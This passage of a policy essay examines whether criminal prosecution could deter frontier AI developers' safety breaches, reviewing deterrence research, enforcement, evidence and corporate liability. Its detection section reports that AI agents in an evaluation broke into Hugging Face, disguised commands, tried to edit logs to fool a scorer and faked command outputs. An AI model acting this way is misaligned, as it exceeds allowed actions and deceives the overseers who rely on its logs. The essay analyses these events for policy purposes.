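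Because prison is costly, Shavell would reserve it for people who are at fault. If everyone who caused harm went to prison, society would also pay to imprison people whose conduct was worthwhile despite the harm. His economic argument therefore leads to much the same requirement that other theorists derive from blame. His theory also implies that punishing someone whom no sentence could deter has no deterrent value. A founder who sincerely believes that humanity's survival depends on her company being first might be such a person, although prison would still keep her from running the company.

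On this reasoning, the last-resort test is hard to meet for most breaches of today's frontier AI laws. If a $1 million penalty doesn't deter a large developer, the natural remedy is to raise the penalty and improve detection. Prison is easier to justify for a manager whose personal gain exceeds any fine she could pay, or for company leaders who evade a licensing system altogether.

| Instrument | When it acts | What officials need to know | Whom it reaches | Main failure |
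|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | After a breach, with or without harm | That a breach occurred; to set the amount, the gain and the chance of detection | Companies and individuals, up to what they can pay | The fine needed may exceed the legal maximum or the offender's wealth |
| Damages | After harm, including near misses | Who caused the harm and how large it was; under negligence rules, also what care was reasonable | Developers, up to their wealth and insurance | The largest disasters leave too little money, or nobody able to sue |
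| Licensing | Before training or release, then throughout use | How dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards work | Every developer that applies, careful or careless | Review may be slow or mistaken, and evaders need another sanction |
| Prosecution | After a breach, with or without harm | What the accused did and, usually, their state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Companies and individuals, including people who cannot pay a sufficient fine | Proof is difficult, prison is costly and mistakes ruin lives |

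## Does the threat of prosecution make companies safer?

The formula for an adequate fine assumes that doubling the chance of a penalty deters a company as much as doubling the penalty. Research on ordinary crime contradicts this. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent". People who expect to get away with a crime have little reason to care about the sentence. If AI developers think the same way, an audit that would probably reveal a skipped safety test should deter them more than raising the maximum sentence from two years to five.

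Most of this research concerns street crime, and companies may behave differently because they have lawyers who study the penalties. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, a paper on how businesses comply with environmental law, describes the earlier evidence on which of the two deters more as mixed. Earnhart and Friesen (2012) explain in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* that the two effects are hard to separate because researchers have to find out what businesses believe about each. The threat that companies face today is often remote. Ozymy and Jarrell Ozymy found that polluters ran a very low risk of detection and prosecution.

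### Pooling 265 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a review of 265 quantitative studies, published and unpublished, of whether laws and their enforcement reduce corporate offending. Its definition of corporate crime includes breaches of civil and regulatory rules, so the results cover fines as well as prosecutions.

Many of the results are correlations, where a positive number means that more enforcement went with less offending. For punitive sanctions, the average was 0.03 across 11 studies of individuals and 0.08 across 10 studies of companies. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for regulatory policies such as inspections were contradictory. On average, eight studies that compared groups of companies showed a large deterrent effect, while 18 that measured correlations showed slightly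 more offending with more enforcement.

Only combinations of different measures had a consistent effect. The average correlations were statistically significant but small, at 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a journal article based on the same project, also favors combining measures and connects the finding to Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

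The weak result for punishment does not prove that punishment fails. Many of the studies compared companies at a single point in time, and companies that break the law more often also attract more sanctions, which can hide a deterrent effect. Other flaws probably exaggerate deterrence, because studies without experiments or statistical controls tended to find larger effects. Most of the averages combine fewer than ten studies. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the later article by Schell-Busey and colleagues.

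A legislature considering an AI offense needs to know how much safer prosecution would make companies than fines and inspections alone. The success of combined measures is encouraging, but it doesn't show that prosecution helps, because a combination could consist of only inspections and civil fines.

### What managers say they would do

*Why Managers Fail to do the Right Thing* (2007), by Sally Simpson, the criminologist who led the 2014 review, and two co-authors, reports a survey of 78 managers and business students. Participants read short stories about a manager who fixes prices, pays a bribe or breaks an emissions limit, then said how likely they would be to do the same. Their answers depended on their moral view of the act and on what they expected to happen if people found out but the authorities did not. The threat of legal action affected their answers only indirectly, by influencing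 these judgments.

A later experiment by Simpson's team found a more direct effect. The team collected 237 responses from 161 people, most of whom regularly dealt with environmental decisions at work. They responded to stories about a manager who ignored an order from the environmental regulator, or one who deliberately released a toxic substance into a waterway at well above the permitted level. In about 70% of the responses, people said there was no chance they would act like the manager. Each one-unit rise on a scale of perceived legal risk cut the odds of being willing to offend by 43%. Each one-unit rise on a similar scale for informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of colleagues, cut the odds by 51%. Company hotlines, ethics training and random audits had no significant effect.

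The legal scale combined the risk of arrest with the risk of being sued personally, so the experiment cannot show whether criminal law made the difference. The researchers randomly varied the stories but could not randomly vary people's beliefs about getting caught, and participants who disliked the idea of polluting may have overestimated that risk. Only about 12% of the larger group invited to take part logged in to the survey.

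Actual behavior has been harder to explain than what people say they would do. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) analyzed company-level data and found little evidence that either punishment or cooperation deterred violations. The 2014 review generally found stronger deterrence in studies based on self-reports than in those based on official records.

### Does stigma need a conviction?

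Informal consequences matter so much in these experiments that publicity alone might deter companies. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, adopted a common rule for publicizing its civil penalties, which don't require a criminal conviction. If an inspection led to penalties above $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the local office would issue a press release.

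The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA publicizes the first, so Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces near each of the two. A 2017 draft by Johnson reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers, a 73% drop. Serious accidents also became less common.

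Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft gave a deliberately cautious figure of at least 40, so the exact number deserves little weight, but even 40 implies that a press release has a large effect.

Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) is the best-designed study of the question, and it shows that regulators can harm a company's reputation enough to change its competitors' behavior without a criminal case. But workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions, probably because workers there used the news to demand safer conditions. Shame seems to have mattered less than having somebody nearby who could punish the company for a bad record. Johnson did not test whether a conviction would have had a larger effect than a publicized penalty.

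### Polluters in court

The closest evidence on criminal trials comes from Germany, where Almer and Goeschl's *Environmental crime and punishment* found that criminal sanctions deter environmental crime and that standing trial is among the strongest deterrents. An early version of the analysis used records from 15 of the 16 German states, mostly for 1995 to 2005. When the share of suspects who faced trial rose by one percentage point, reported crime fell by about 1%. A similar rise in the share of convicted offenders who went to prison went with a fall of 1.3% to 1.6%. The conviction rate and heavy fines had no clear effect.

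In *The Sopranos redux*, Almer and Goeschl found a deterrent effect on illegal waste disposal across 44 districts of one German state. German courts rarely imposed prison or large fines for these offenses, so Almer and Goeschl suspect that the accused fear for their reputations. This pattern fits Duff's view that a public trial matters in itself.

There are reasons to doubt this result. When the early analysis used the previous year's enforcement figures, to give offenders time to learn about them, the estimated effect of trials shrank by more than 80% and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect of prison stayed fairly large but also lost significance. Reported crime can also fall because fewer people report it. Most of the offenses were illegal waste disposal. German law does not convict companies, so the defendants were individuals, and many were probably not executives.

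Civil fines can also have strong effects. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds over the following year. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Inspections that did not lead to a fine had no detectable effect.

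Neither study compares prosecution with fines for the same conduct. Faure (2012) comes closer by comparing places that relied mainly on prosecution with the Netherlands and Germany, which also widely used administrative sanctions. He argues that because administrative cases are cheaper, an agency with a fixed budget should use them alongside prosecution, and that the combination may deter more than prosecution alone. His argument supports keeping criminal law for some cases, but it gives little reason to prosecute breaches that a regulator could punish at lower cost.

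### Prison for managers, settlements for companies

Unlike a fine on the company, a prison sentence falls on the manager who chose to break the law. Managers also tend to have more to lose than most offenders, including a professional reputation and a high future income, so even a short sentence could frighten them.

There is some evidence that personal legal threats deter managers. Simpson's team examined threats against the manager and the company separately, and found that those against the manager were more strongly and consistently associated with managers' intentions. Officials in the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division have described price-fixing cartels that operated abroad but avoided the United States because their executives feared prison. These accounts are plausible, but prosecutors have an interest in believing them, and no one knows how many cartels ignored the threat.

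Managers will fear prison only if they think prosecutors will charge them, and large companies often settle. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but suspend the case, often for about three years, while the company pays penalties, cooperates and reforms its practices. They drop the charge if the company complies. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they usually file no charge. American prosecutors came to rely on both after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen was indicted in 2002 and then collapsed, leaving thousands of employees without jobs.

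These agreements spare employees and customers, but they make the criminal case much like a large civil penalty, with no trial or verdict and with shareholders bearing most of the cost. Brandon Garrett, a law professor who collects the agreements, found that prosecutors charged no individuals in about two-thirds of those reached between 2001 and 2014.

Boeing's case shows how long a company can avoid a conviction. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiring to defraud regulators about the 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The department deferred the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. In May 2024 it said that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. Prosecutors made a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing in 2025, and the judge dismissed the charge that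 November. A jury had acquitted the only employee charged, a former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

Settlements may still improve deterrence if they encourage companies to confess. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division said it would decline to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and fix the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. If Nagin's finding applies to companies, it is worth accepting less severe penalties to detect more misconduct. This approach works best when the company also hands over evidence against the managers responsible and prosecutors use it. An agreement that also protects the managers loses criminal law's main advantage over a fine.

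Frontier developers would be strong candidates for lenient settlements. A conviction can exclude a company from government contracts, and officials who regard AI as vital to national security would hesitate to cripple a leading developer. Managers could reasonably expect this and take the threat of prosecution less seriously.

### Would AI developers respond like polluters?

In some ways, frontier developers should be easier to deter than the companies in these studies. There are so few of them that they would all hear about a prosecution quickly, whereas a paper mill might never learn that another mill across the state was fined. Their legal departments are large enough to turn a new offense into internal rules. Journalists, investors and researchers also follow them closely, so a penalty would become known even without an official press release.

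Employees of AI companies may also play the role that unions played in Johnson's study. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. This shows that staff have leverage, but they used it to restore a chief executive. They might not use it to oppose a release that would raise the value of their shares.

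In the later experiment by Simpson's team, informal costs deterred people less when offending promised to help their careers. As the expected informal costs rose from low to high, the predicted chance of being willing to offend fell from 31% to 6% for participants who saw no career benefit, and only from 47% to 30% for those who saw a moderate one. The difference between the two groups was only marginally significant, but it is worrying for an industry in which a few weeks' lead may be worth billions of dollars.

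Moral conviction could also affect frontier AI developers differently. An earlier study by Simpson found that managers with strong moral objections to an offense hardly considered its costs and benefits, while legal threats did deter managers whose objections were weak. A frontier developer's leaders may believe they have a moral duty to reach advanced AI before a less careful rival. Their conscience would then push them toward breaking rules that slow them down, and studies of bribery and pollution were not designed to examine that situation.

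The studies also measure violations that happen often, such as illegal dumping or missing guardrails. An AI offense would be meant to prevent a disaster that may never happen, and reducing violations might not reduce that risk proportionately. Suppose a law prevents nine out of ten skipped tests. If the tenth involves the most capable model, where the developer has the most to gain from speed, most of the danger could remain. Researchers would have difficulty detecting this because there are too few frontier developers to compare and no past catastrophes to count.

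Finally, deterrence depends on a record of enforcement. The paper mills responded because they had seen the regulator fine someone, but California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. A severe criminal penalty would not make up for the missing record if developers doubted that anyone would use it. Regulators could start to build that record by penalizing smaller breaches, such as late incident reports, and publicizing each case.

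## Could these crimes be detected and proved?

Regulators cannot penalize a breach, even a late incident report, until someone tells them about it. Much of what a frontier developer does leaves no trace outside the company, and a skipped evaluation has no victim to complain. A new offense passes the enforceability test only if investigators can get from the first sign of trouble to a fair verdict at an acceptable cost. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how far investigators could get today.

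### The first report

Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion itself. OpenAI did not realize that its agents were responsible until at least a week after they began to misbehave, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the intrusion.

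Incident-reporting laws are meant to cover such cases, but they may not have covered this one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), first published by Lawfare, compares the break-in with the laws of California, New York and Illinois. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three of these categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe as the laws define it. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

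In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the incident arguably fell outside the evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest reporting condition to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. They concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report.

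The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research in August partly answered one of these questions. It found that agents had disguised some commands and tried to edit logs, mostly to fool an automated scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Lawyers could still argue about whether fooling a developer's scorer counts as deceiving the developer. A legislature should not threaten anyone with prison for failing to file a report when specialists can't say whether the report was required.

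Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected behavior and security failures before harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, comes closer to this. It would give developers 72 hours to report a loss of control over a model, even if no one was hurt, and an escape from a sandbox would probably qualify. But the bill and the state laws require reports to contain little more than the date, a brief summary or an explanation of why the incident qualifies. An official could not tell from such a report whether anyone had committed a crime.

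### Insiders and resident assessors

Employees usually know more than any report contains. According to a senator's letter published by Capitol Releases (2026), an OpenAI staff member told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" internally.

California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package store and sees agents breaking into it might not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't cover the staff of outside contractors,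 such as the one that left Anthropic's test environments open to the internet. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections.

Legislators could also pay whistleblowers for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. California's frontier AI law caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million, so a 30% award would be at most $300,000. That may not tempt a senior researcher who could lose shares worth far more.

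Outside evaluators are another possible source of evidence. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

Two developers have since moved in that direction. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR itself had considerably less access and freedom to publish when it reviewed Anthropic's August report.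 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that internal document, and Anthropic had the right to block its publication, though it made no redactions.

OpenAI followed in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

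Assessors depend on contracts with AI developers for access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records. Redactions in the assessors' reports could also remove details a prosecutor needs. A grand jury could demand the unredacted version, because American law gives assessors no equivalent of attorney-client privilege. If that happened often, though, developers might narrow the assessors' access or stop inviting them.

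### Getting evidence and trusting it

Prosecutors do not need new powers to demand a developer's records, because a grand jury can issue subpoenas and a judge can approve a search. State officials have already used civil powers against OpenAI. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Alabama subpoenaed the company in August under consumer-protection laws, after 15 states had demanded records and tighter controls.

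However, no public agency has the job of investigating AI incidents. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited this one. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence after a crash, and its conclusions about the cause cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal office to receive AI incident reports but give it no subpoena power.

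In a July post summarized by The Decoder, METR estimated that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the behavior. In the most thorough version, they would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changed.

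The actual investigation at OpenAI was much smaller. METR (2026) planned to spend two days on the company's premises, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, partly because of gaps in the data. The AI tools used to read the transcripts would have cost about $400,000 at list prices, although OpenAI bore the expense. That is 40% of California's maximum penalty for a violation, and it excludes the investigators' pay. The investigators could not question the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A statute could require developers to preserve models and logs after an incident and to give investigators supervised access.

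Defense lawyers would find much to attack in this evidence. Agents had deliberately produced false command outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts. The false outputs that investigators saw were easy to notice, and nobody saw an agent alter the original source of the transcripts, but a more careful agent might leave less obvious traces. METR has since urged developers to protect monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems may start covering up misbehavior.

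American federal judges admit expert evidence only if the method behind it is reliable, which depends partly on whether anyone has tested it and knows its error rate. A prosecution expert who had used AI to read 1,300 transcripts would have to say how often the AI misread them. According to a thread in the archive of The Code, a newsletter, the investigators had no strong reason to think their AI tools would sabotage the work, but they expected such investigations to get harder.

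### Cause and state of mind

If the crime requires harm, prosecutors must also prove what caused it. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin and several other drugs, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court held that this evidence was not enough to give the dealer the longer sentence that the law imposed where "death results" from the drug.

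A prosecutor would face the same problem if a terrorist used a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The chat logs might show that the model gave useful advice, but the terrorist may also have had textbooks, a chemistry degree and a second model. Under the rule in *Burrage*, the jury would have to be sure that the victims would not have died without the first model's help.

Causation is easier to prove when AI agents act by themselves, because logs can connect their commands to the damage. Proving why the agents acted that way is much harder. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, warns against inferring bad intent from a bad action, since alarming behavior often has a harmless explanation. The post also describes finding the real explanation as a difficult technical problem. A prosecutor can avoid that problem if the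 offense depends on what the developer's staff did and knew, rather than on what the model was trying to do.

Proving what the staff knew is difficult for a different reason. At a Senate hearing in September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that autonomous systems fit badly with criminal statutes that depend on human intent (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He urged Congress to consider strict liability when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

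According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had already called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once researchers knew of the problem. A jury would need more than that to find criminal recklessness. The May and June warnings may have reached different people at OpenAI, and to convict any one of them, a prosecutor would have to prove that this person recognized a substantial risk and ignored it. The on-call responders' advice not to stop the run might equally show that they had misunderstood the danger.

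Developers keep a lot of written evidence, including chat messages, alerts and approval records. A release log, an empty results folder and one message might be enough to prove that a manager knowingly released a model without a required evaluation.

### The right to silence

Prosecutors can obtain those messages even if the people who wrote them refuse to testify. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination in US law, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court applied this rule to the sole shareholder of his companies. He had to produce their records even though doing so might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell the jury that he had handed them over. EU competition law protects companies somewhat more, since they need not give answers that admit an infringement.

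An engineer can still decline to explain her messages, and prosecutors may need her explanation. They can compel her to testify by granting her immunity, but then they can't use her testimony, or any evidence derived from it, against her. That restriction can ruin a later case against her. In 1990 an appeals court overturned the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on what he had told Congress under immunity. A Senate committee could damage a prosecution in the same way if it granted immunity to get quick answers about an AI incident.

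The privilege also affects how legislators should write reporting duties. An engineer required by law to report her own mistakes could often refuse if those mistakes might be crimes. A company cannot refuse on this ground, so it makes more sense to impose the duty on the company and encourage individuals to report voluntarily.

### Would staff stop writing things down?

Prosecutors' best evidence would be written warnings from careful employees. If those employees expect a prosecutor to read their emails, they may raise concerns by phone or keep them to themselves. An incident responder may label a near miss as a routine fault. The company would then lose the information it needs to prevent the next incident, and creating the offense could make a catastrophe more likely.

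Some evidence supports this fear. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its takeoff in Amsterdam because another aircraft was crossing the runway, and Dutch prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes in *Just Culture* that incident reports to the Dutch air traffic control organization fell by half in the following year. This evidence comes from only one organization, and something else may have contributed to the fall.

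Corporate hacking investigations offer a closer comparison. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It found that lawyers often told technical investigators not to write a report, and kept the investigators' findings from the victim company's own staff, because they feared civil lawsuits. The threat of prison would give executives at an AI developer a stronger reason to do the same.

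American aviation deals with this problem by having one agency collect reports and another punish violations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports since 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before analyzing the reports.

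A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the mistake from another source and finds a violation. She must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection excludes deliberate violations, accidents, criminal offenses and cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents to accident investigators and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the names attached, so prosecutors can still pursue deliberate wrongdoing.

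Legislators could not simply copy these exclusions for AI. If skipping an evaluation became a crime, an exclusion for "criminal offenses" would remove protection from the conduct that regulators most want to hear about. The EU's aviation rules are a better model because they define the exclusion mainly by fault. People lose their protection from employers' sanctions if they commit wilful misconduct, or if they show a manifest and severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

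An AI rule could give an individual immunity from prosecution for an unintended breach if she reported it to an independent body within ten days of discovering it. She would lose the immunity if she had intended harm, knowingly broken a specific safety duty, consciously ignored a serious danger, lied in the report or destroyed evidence. Prosecutors could not use the report against her, but they could still use logs and messages that existed before it. The company would get a smaller penalty for prompt reporting rather than immunity, because immunity could let it take risks and avoid punishment by reporting the breaches.

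Under such a rule, a responder who wrongly judged a leaking sandbox to be harmless could report the error without fear of prosecution. The rule would not protect a manager who read a warning that agents were attacking real companies and kept the test running to meet a deadline. Some staff would still worry that a prosecutor might treat their mistake as a deliberate choice. The immunity would be more reliable if the independent body decided who qualified and prosecutors had to accept its decision.

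### Moving abroad

A developer could also avoid prosecution by moving to a country where the conduct is not a crime. This worry took up part of the September hearing. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let AI agents run out of control.

A developer could not easily escape a criminal statute by moving abroad. The EU AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and a criminal statute could do the same. A developer that moved would have to comply anyway or give up its customers in that market. It would also need power, staff and advanced chips, and the United States already controls exports of those chips. No company would move to avoid a $10 million test, though it might to avoid a ban on its main product.

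Individuals abroad are harder to prosecute because extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, which a new AI offense often would not be. A law that depends on sales would also not cover a company that trained a dangerous model abroad and used it only internally. That gap matters because the model behind most of the July attack was not intended for release. Moving between American states is much easier than leaving the country, which is a reason to put any serious offense in federal law.

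Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can relocate. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that companies may turn to Chinese models if they think the government could suddenly suspend American ones through an opaque process. The letter concerned the administration's suspension of two Anthropic models in June, but unpredictable prosecutions could have a similar effect.

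### Whom would prosecutors choose?

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so every charge would single out a famous company, often one with political friends and enemies. Voters elect the attorney general in most US states. According to the newsletter Control Plane, Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, and said that prosecutors had reviewed logs in which ChatGPT allegedly advised the suspect on guns and ammunition. The investigation may be well founded, but it shows that a single state official can open one into a leading developer.

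A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows how hard it can be to separate security from politics. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,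 according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

These were not criminal cases, and the rulings do not directly contradict each other because the courts applied different statutes. But judges disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully against a company that had publicly opposed it. Prosecuting that company for a vaguely defined safety offense would raise the same suspicion of retaliation, fairly or not.

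American courts offer limited help to defendants who allege selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), they must show that prosecutors spared others in a similar position and had a discriminatory purpose. A developer might have no comparable rival, or might not know which tests its rivals had skipped. Public audit results would make the comparison easier. Legislators could also require a referral from an independent technical agency before any charge, and require prosecutors to publish their reasons for declining a referral. These measures would not rule out political prosecutions, but they would make it harder for officials to charge one developer for something they had openly excused in another.

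## Who would be guilty: the company, its officers or its engineers?

Only people can go to prison, but those who knew most about a dangerous release may have had little say in it. A company can pay a large fine. Because it acts and thinks only through people, the law needs a rule about whose crimes count as the company's.

### How courts convict companies

American federal courts hold a company responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The Supreme Court approved it for criminal cases in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after a railroad's managers had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company. The employee can be junior. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), an appeals court upheld the company's conviction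 for what a purchasing agent had done against its instructions.

English law ties a company's guilt to the conduct of its senior people. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords decided that a store manager's carelessness did not count as the supermarket chain's own, because he was not part of its directing mind. Parliament began widening this rule in 2023. A company can now be guilty if one of its senior managers commits the crime while acting within their authority, according to Slabe, a former policy adviser who studies AI liability at ERA Cambridge.

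Suppose it were a crime to knowingly release a model without a required evaluation, and a mid-level manager did so to beat a competitor. She and the company would both be guilty in the United States, but in England the company would be guilty only if she helped to run a substantial part of its business.

### When no employee committed the crime

Suppose that an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, and that nobody at the company wanted or expected it to. The company would not be convicted under either rule, because the agent is not an employee, let alone a senior manager, and the law does not treat it as having knowledge or intentions that a court could attribute to the company.

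Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, described this gap on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). His examples include a trading algorithm that uses inside information and competing retailers' algorithms that all arrive at the same inflated price. If an employee designed the algorithm to break the law, the ordinary rule is enough. An employee may also have been reckless, but many important corporate crimes require purpose or knowledge. A system that teaches itself can also do harm even though everyone who built it was blameless. Diamantis worries that companies will automate too early because a machine's misconduct exposes them to less liability than an employee's.

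Blame can fall on the person operating a system instead of the company or its engineers, as it did after one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts that prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company or its engineers, and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device. She was at fault, but she had not designed the car or decided to test it on public roads.

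AI agents that hire people would widen the gap. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an agent that plans a crime and recruits workers through online platforms to carry out the physical steps. Each worker might run an innocent-looking errand without knowing the plan, and the user might have asked only for something legal. Krook proposes holding developers responsible for such crimes through corporate governance rules and strict liability offenses covering public harm and systemic risks.

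Diamantis would rather extend the existing rule to algorithms. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argues that the law treats employees' acts as the company's because the company controls their work, benefits from it and is best placed to correct them, and that these reasons apply equally to the algorithms it runs. Under the test in *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), a company "employs" an algorithm that it substantially controls and substantially benefits from, and should be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. To supply the guilty mind, he would treat the company as having whatever mental state a court would infer if employees had shown the same pattern of behavior.

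The idea does not require treating AI systems as legal persons, but it fits frontier models imperfectly. An agent that has escaped its sandbox is no longer fully under its developer's control, so a court would have to interpret control as the power to design the system, confine it and switch it off. Slabe adds that a pattern of harmful conduct may be hard to prove, and objects that the rule ignores precautions. A developer that had spent heavily on containment would be as guilty as one that had spent nothing, though the same is already true of companies whose employees commit crimes against orders. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) acknowledges that the problem is difficult and finds that most available models of liability fail his criteria.

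### A crime of failing to prevent harm

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Slabe proposed a corporate offense that would not require a guilty employee. He based it on section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes it a crime for a large organization to fail to prevent fraud. Under section 199, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with the organization, such as an employee or agent, committed a fraud intending to benefit it. The organization is then guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

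Under the offense Slabe proposes, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute and that the defendant developed and deployed that system. Using a model inside the company would count as deployment. The prosecution would not have to show that the AI knew or intended anything.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. It would have to prove this only on the balance of probabilities, the civil standard. Slabe puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence. He calls this essentially a negligence offense in which the defendant has to disprove negligence.

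Section 199, the British offense it is based on, requires a fraud, so someone must have been dishonest. Slabe's version is wider in that it requires harm instead, so prosecutors would not have to match a machine's behavior to the elements of hacking or theft. But a medical model that gave bad advice, or a trading model that misjudged a market, could also do great harm without doing anything that resembles a crime. A legislature would have to limit the kinds of harm covered as well as the amount, and Slabe specifies neither.

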